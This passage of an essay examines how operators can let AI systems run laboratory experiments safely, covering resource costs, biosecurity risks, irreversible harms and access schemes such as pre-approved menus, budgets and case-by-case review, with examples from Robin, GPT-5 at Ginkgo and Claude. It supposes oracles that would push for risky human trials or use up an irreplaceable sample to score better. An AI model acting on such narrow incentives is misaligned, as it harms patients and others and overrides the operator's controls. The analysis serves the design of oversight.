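More DNA of the same kind may not settle the question. Suppose the system either protects its virus from rival viruses or helps it copy itself, and either function would leave the same repeats beside the same enzyme. Another thousand examples of the pattern would then not help to choose between the two explanations. A scientist could instead remove the system from some viruses and compare how they fare with and without rivals. The two explanations predict different results, so this experiment might settle the question in a few days.

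Some of the missing evidence may already exist where the models cannot access it. Bisht and colleagues point out that scientists rarely publish failed experiments or the practical tricks that make a procedure work. They cite research in which a program trained on unpublished failures outperformed experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds. An oracle with a question about chemistry might therefore do well to request a laboratory's old notebooks before requesting access to the laboratory itself.

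### What a physical experiment does to the world

Physical experiments use up materials and machine time. GPT-5's project tested 36,000 mixtures in four wells each, at 20 microlitres a well, which took just under 3 litres of reaction mixture. That is a small amount for so many experiments, but the project also needed hundreds of plastic plates and time on shared machines. When the laboratory was busy, some reactions sat for up to 30 hours instead of 20, so demand from one project can affect the quality of another's data.

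An experiment can also make something dangerous. The Ginkgo project made a harmless protein, and people supplied the DNA that encoded it. A system that could also choose the DNA could use the same equipment to make a toxin. OpenAI says the work may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its own safety framework. An experiment's result can be hazardous too, since a cheap recipe for making proteins might work for harmful ones. Scientist AI's harm check would have to cover both the experiment and what people could do with the result.

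Other experiments involve people or animals. Robin's first tests put no patients at risk, because they used a line of human cells that laboratories grow routinely. But these tests show only that the cells swallow more beads. Doctors would have to give ripasudil to patients to find out whether it saves their sight. Nature Asia reports that Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests, which for new drugs usually involve animals, and then clinical trials. Ripasudil and KL001 needed the same kind of test in a dish, but a human trial of KL001 would be a much bigger step than one of ripasudil, because doctors have no experience of KL001's side effects. A system scored only on accuracy would prefer the human trial for both drugs, because it would answer the question most directly.

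Finally, some effects are irreversible. A patient who loses sight in a trial may never recover it, and nobody can bring back a microbe that has spread from a laboratory. Even a harmless experiment can use up the only sample. Suppose a biopsy provides enough tissue for only one test. A test available today would yield 0.2 bits of information, and a better one next year would yield 0.6. If the answer can wait, running today's test loses 0.4 bits. An oracle scored only on this month's answer would still run it, because it would gain 0.2 bits this month.

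### Ways of granting experiments

An operator who wants to benefit from experiments without allowing all of them can control access in several ways.

| Arrangement | Documented use | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry out each experiment | Robin | 15 drug tests in two rounds | People can catch mistakes, but may alter the test |
| Pre-approved menu | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | 36,000 mixtures in six months | Few faulty plates, but no way to test what is missing |
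| Budget | Claude's protein designs | Fast until the budget runs out | Depends on how well the system spends it |
| Case-by-case review | Anthropic's enzyme search | Limited by the reviewers' time | Depends on the reviewers' judgement |

Having people do the experiments is slow, but the delay is not always long. According to Rodriques and colleagues, FutureHouse went from the idea for Robin to a finished paper in two and a half months. A skilled scientist may also notice a problem that the instructions don't cover. However, having people do the work can also change the question being tested. Robin's researchers measured how cells swallow beads, although the debris in a real eye comes from other cells.

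A menu is much faster because people approve the ingredients once, and the system can then combine them thousands of times. Its rules need to cover combinations as well as single items. Bleach and ammonia are ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them releases a poisonous gas. Ginkgo's checks mostly tested whether the robots could carry out a design, so a plate of glucose and ribose passed. A menu can also exclude the best answer, as it would have here if nobody had acted on GPT-5's suggestions.

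Anthropic gave Claude a computing budget for designing small proteins that bind to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that in one setting the models could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors in a 48-hour session, enough to run about 260 of them continuously. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that people did little after writing the first prompt. Across 15 targets, more than 20 per cent of the designs worked, although the rate for single targets ranged from zero to 90 per cent. A laboratory budget would limit plates or reagents as this one limited computing.

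A fixed budget of plates and a penalty per plate give an oracle different incentives to experiment. Suppose the nth plate reduces its expected loss by 0.05/n², and it has a budget of 100 plates that it can't put to any other use. It gains by running all 100, although the last one reduces the loss by only 0.000005. If each plate instead deducts 0.001 from its score, it should stop after seven. Neither method prevents harm by itself, because even an experiment that uses only one plate may be dangerous.

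Case-by-case review can stop such an experiment if the reviewer recognises the danger, but it is practical only when there are few enough cases. At ten minutes per case, one person would need 6,000 hours, or almost three years of full-time work, to review each of GPT-5's 36,000 mixtures. Reviewing the 580 whole plates instead would take about 97 hours. In the enzyme search, the agents did the filtering, so people had only 19 reports to read.

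Reviewers are also fallible. When FutureHouse showed experts the same pair of Robin's drug proposals twice, they made the same choice only 61 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. A language model acting as the judge was consistent 88 per cent of the time, though its consistent choices could still be wrong. In the early rounds at Ginkgo, a second language model, acting as a lead scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. Both high- and low-scoring designs produced some of the best mixtures, and the cost continued to fall after the staff stopped using the scores. Different models may also overlook the same possibilities. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 leading models from four providers tended to propose similar hypotheses.

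These results concern the quality of experiments, and a reviewer who can't pick the most productive mixture may still recognise a dangerous one. Review also matters more as the possible harm grows. R&D World quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, advising customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal directly with the US Food and Drug Administration without their involvement.

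Operators can combine these arrangements. Ginkgo's staff reviewed each new reagent before adding it to the menu, and the robots then used it without further approval. People had to make a few dozen decisions instead of 36,000. This worked because the reagents were fairly safe at those volumes and people had already chosen the protein. If GPT-5 had suggested a new piece of DNA, a single approval would have been much riskier, because every later plate could have made whatever that DNA encoded.
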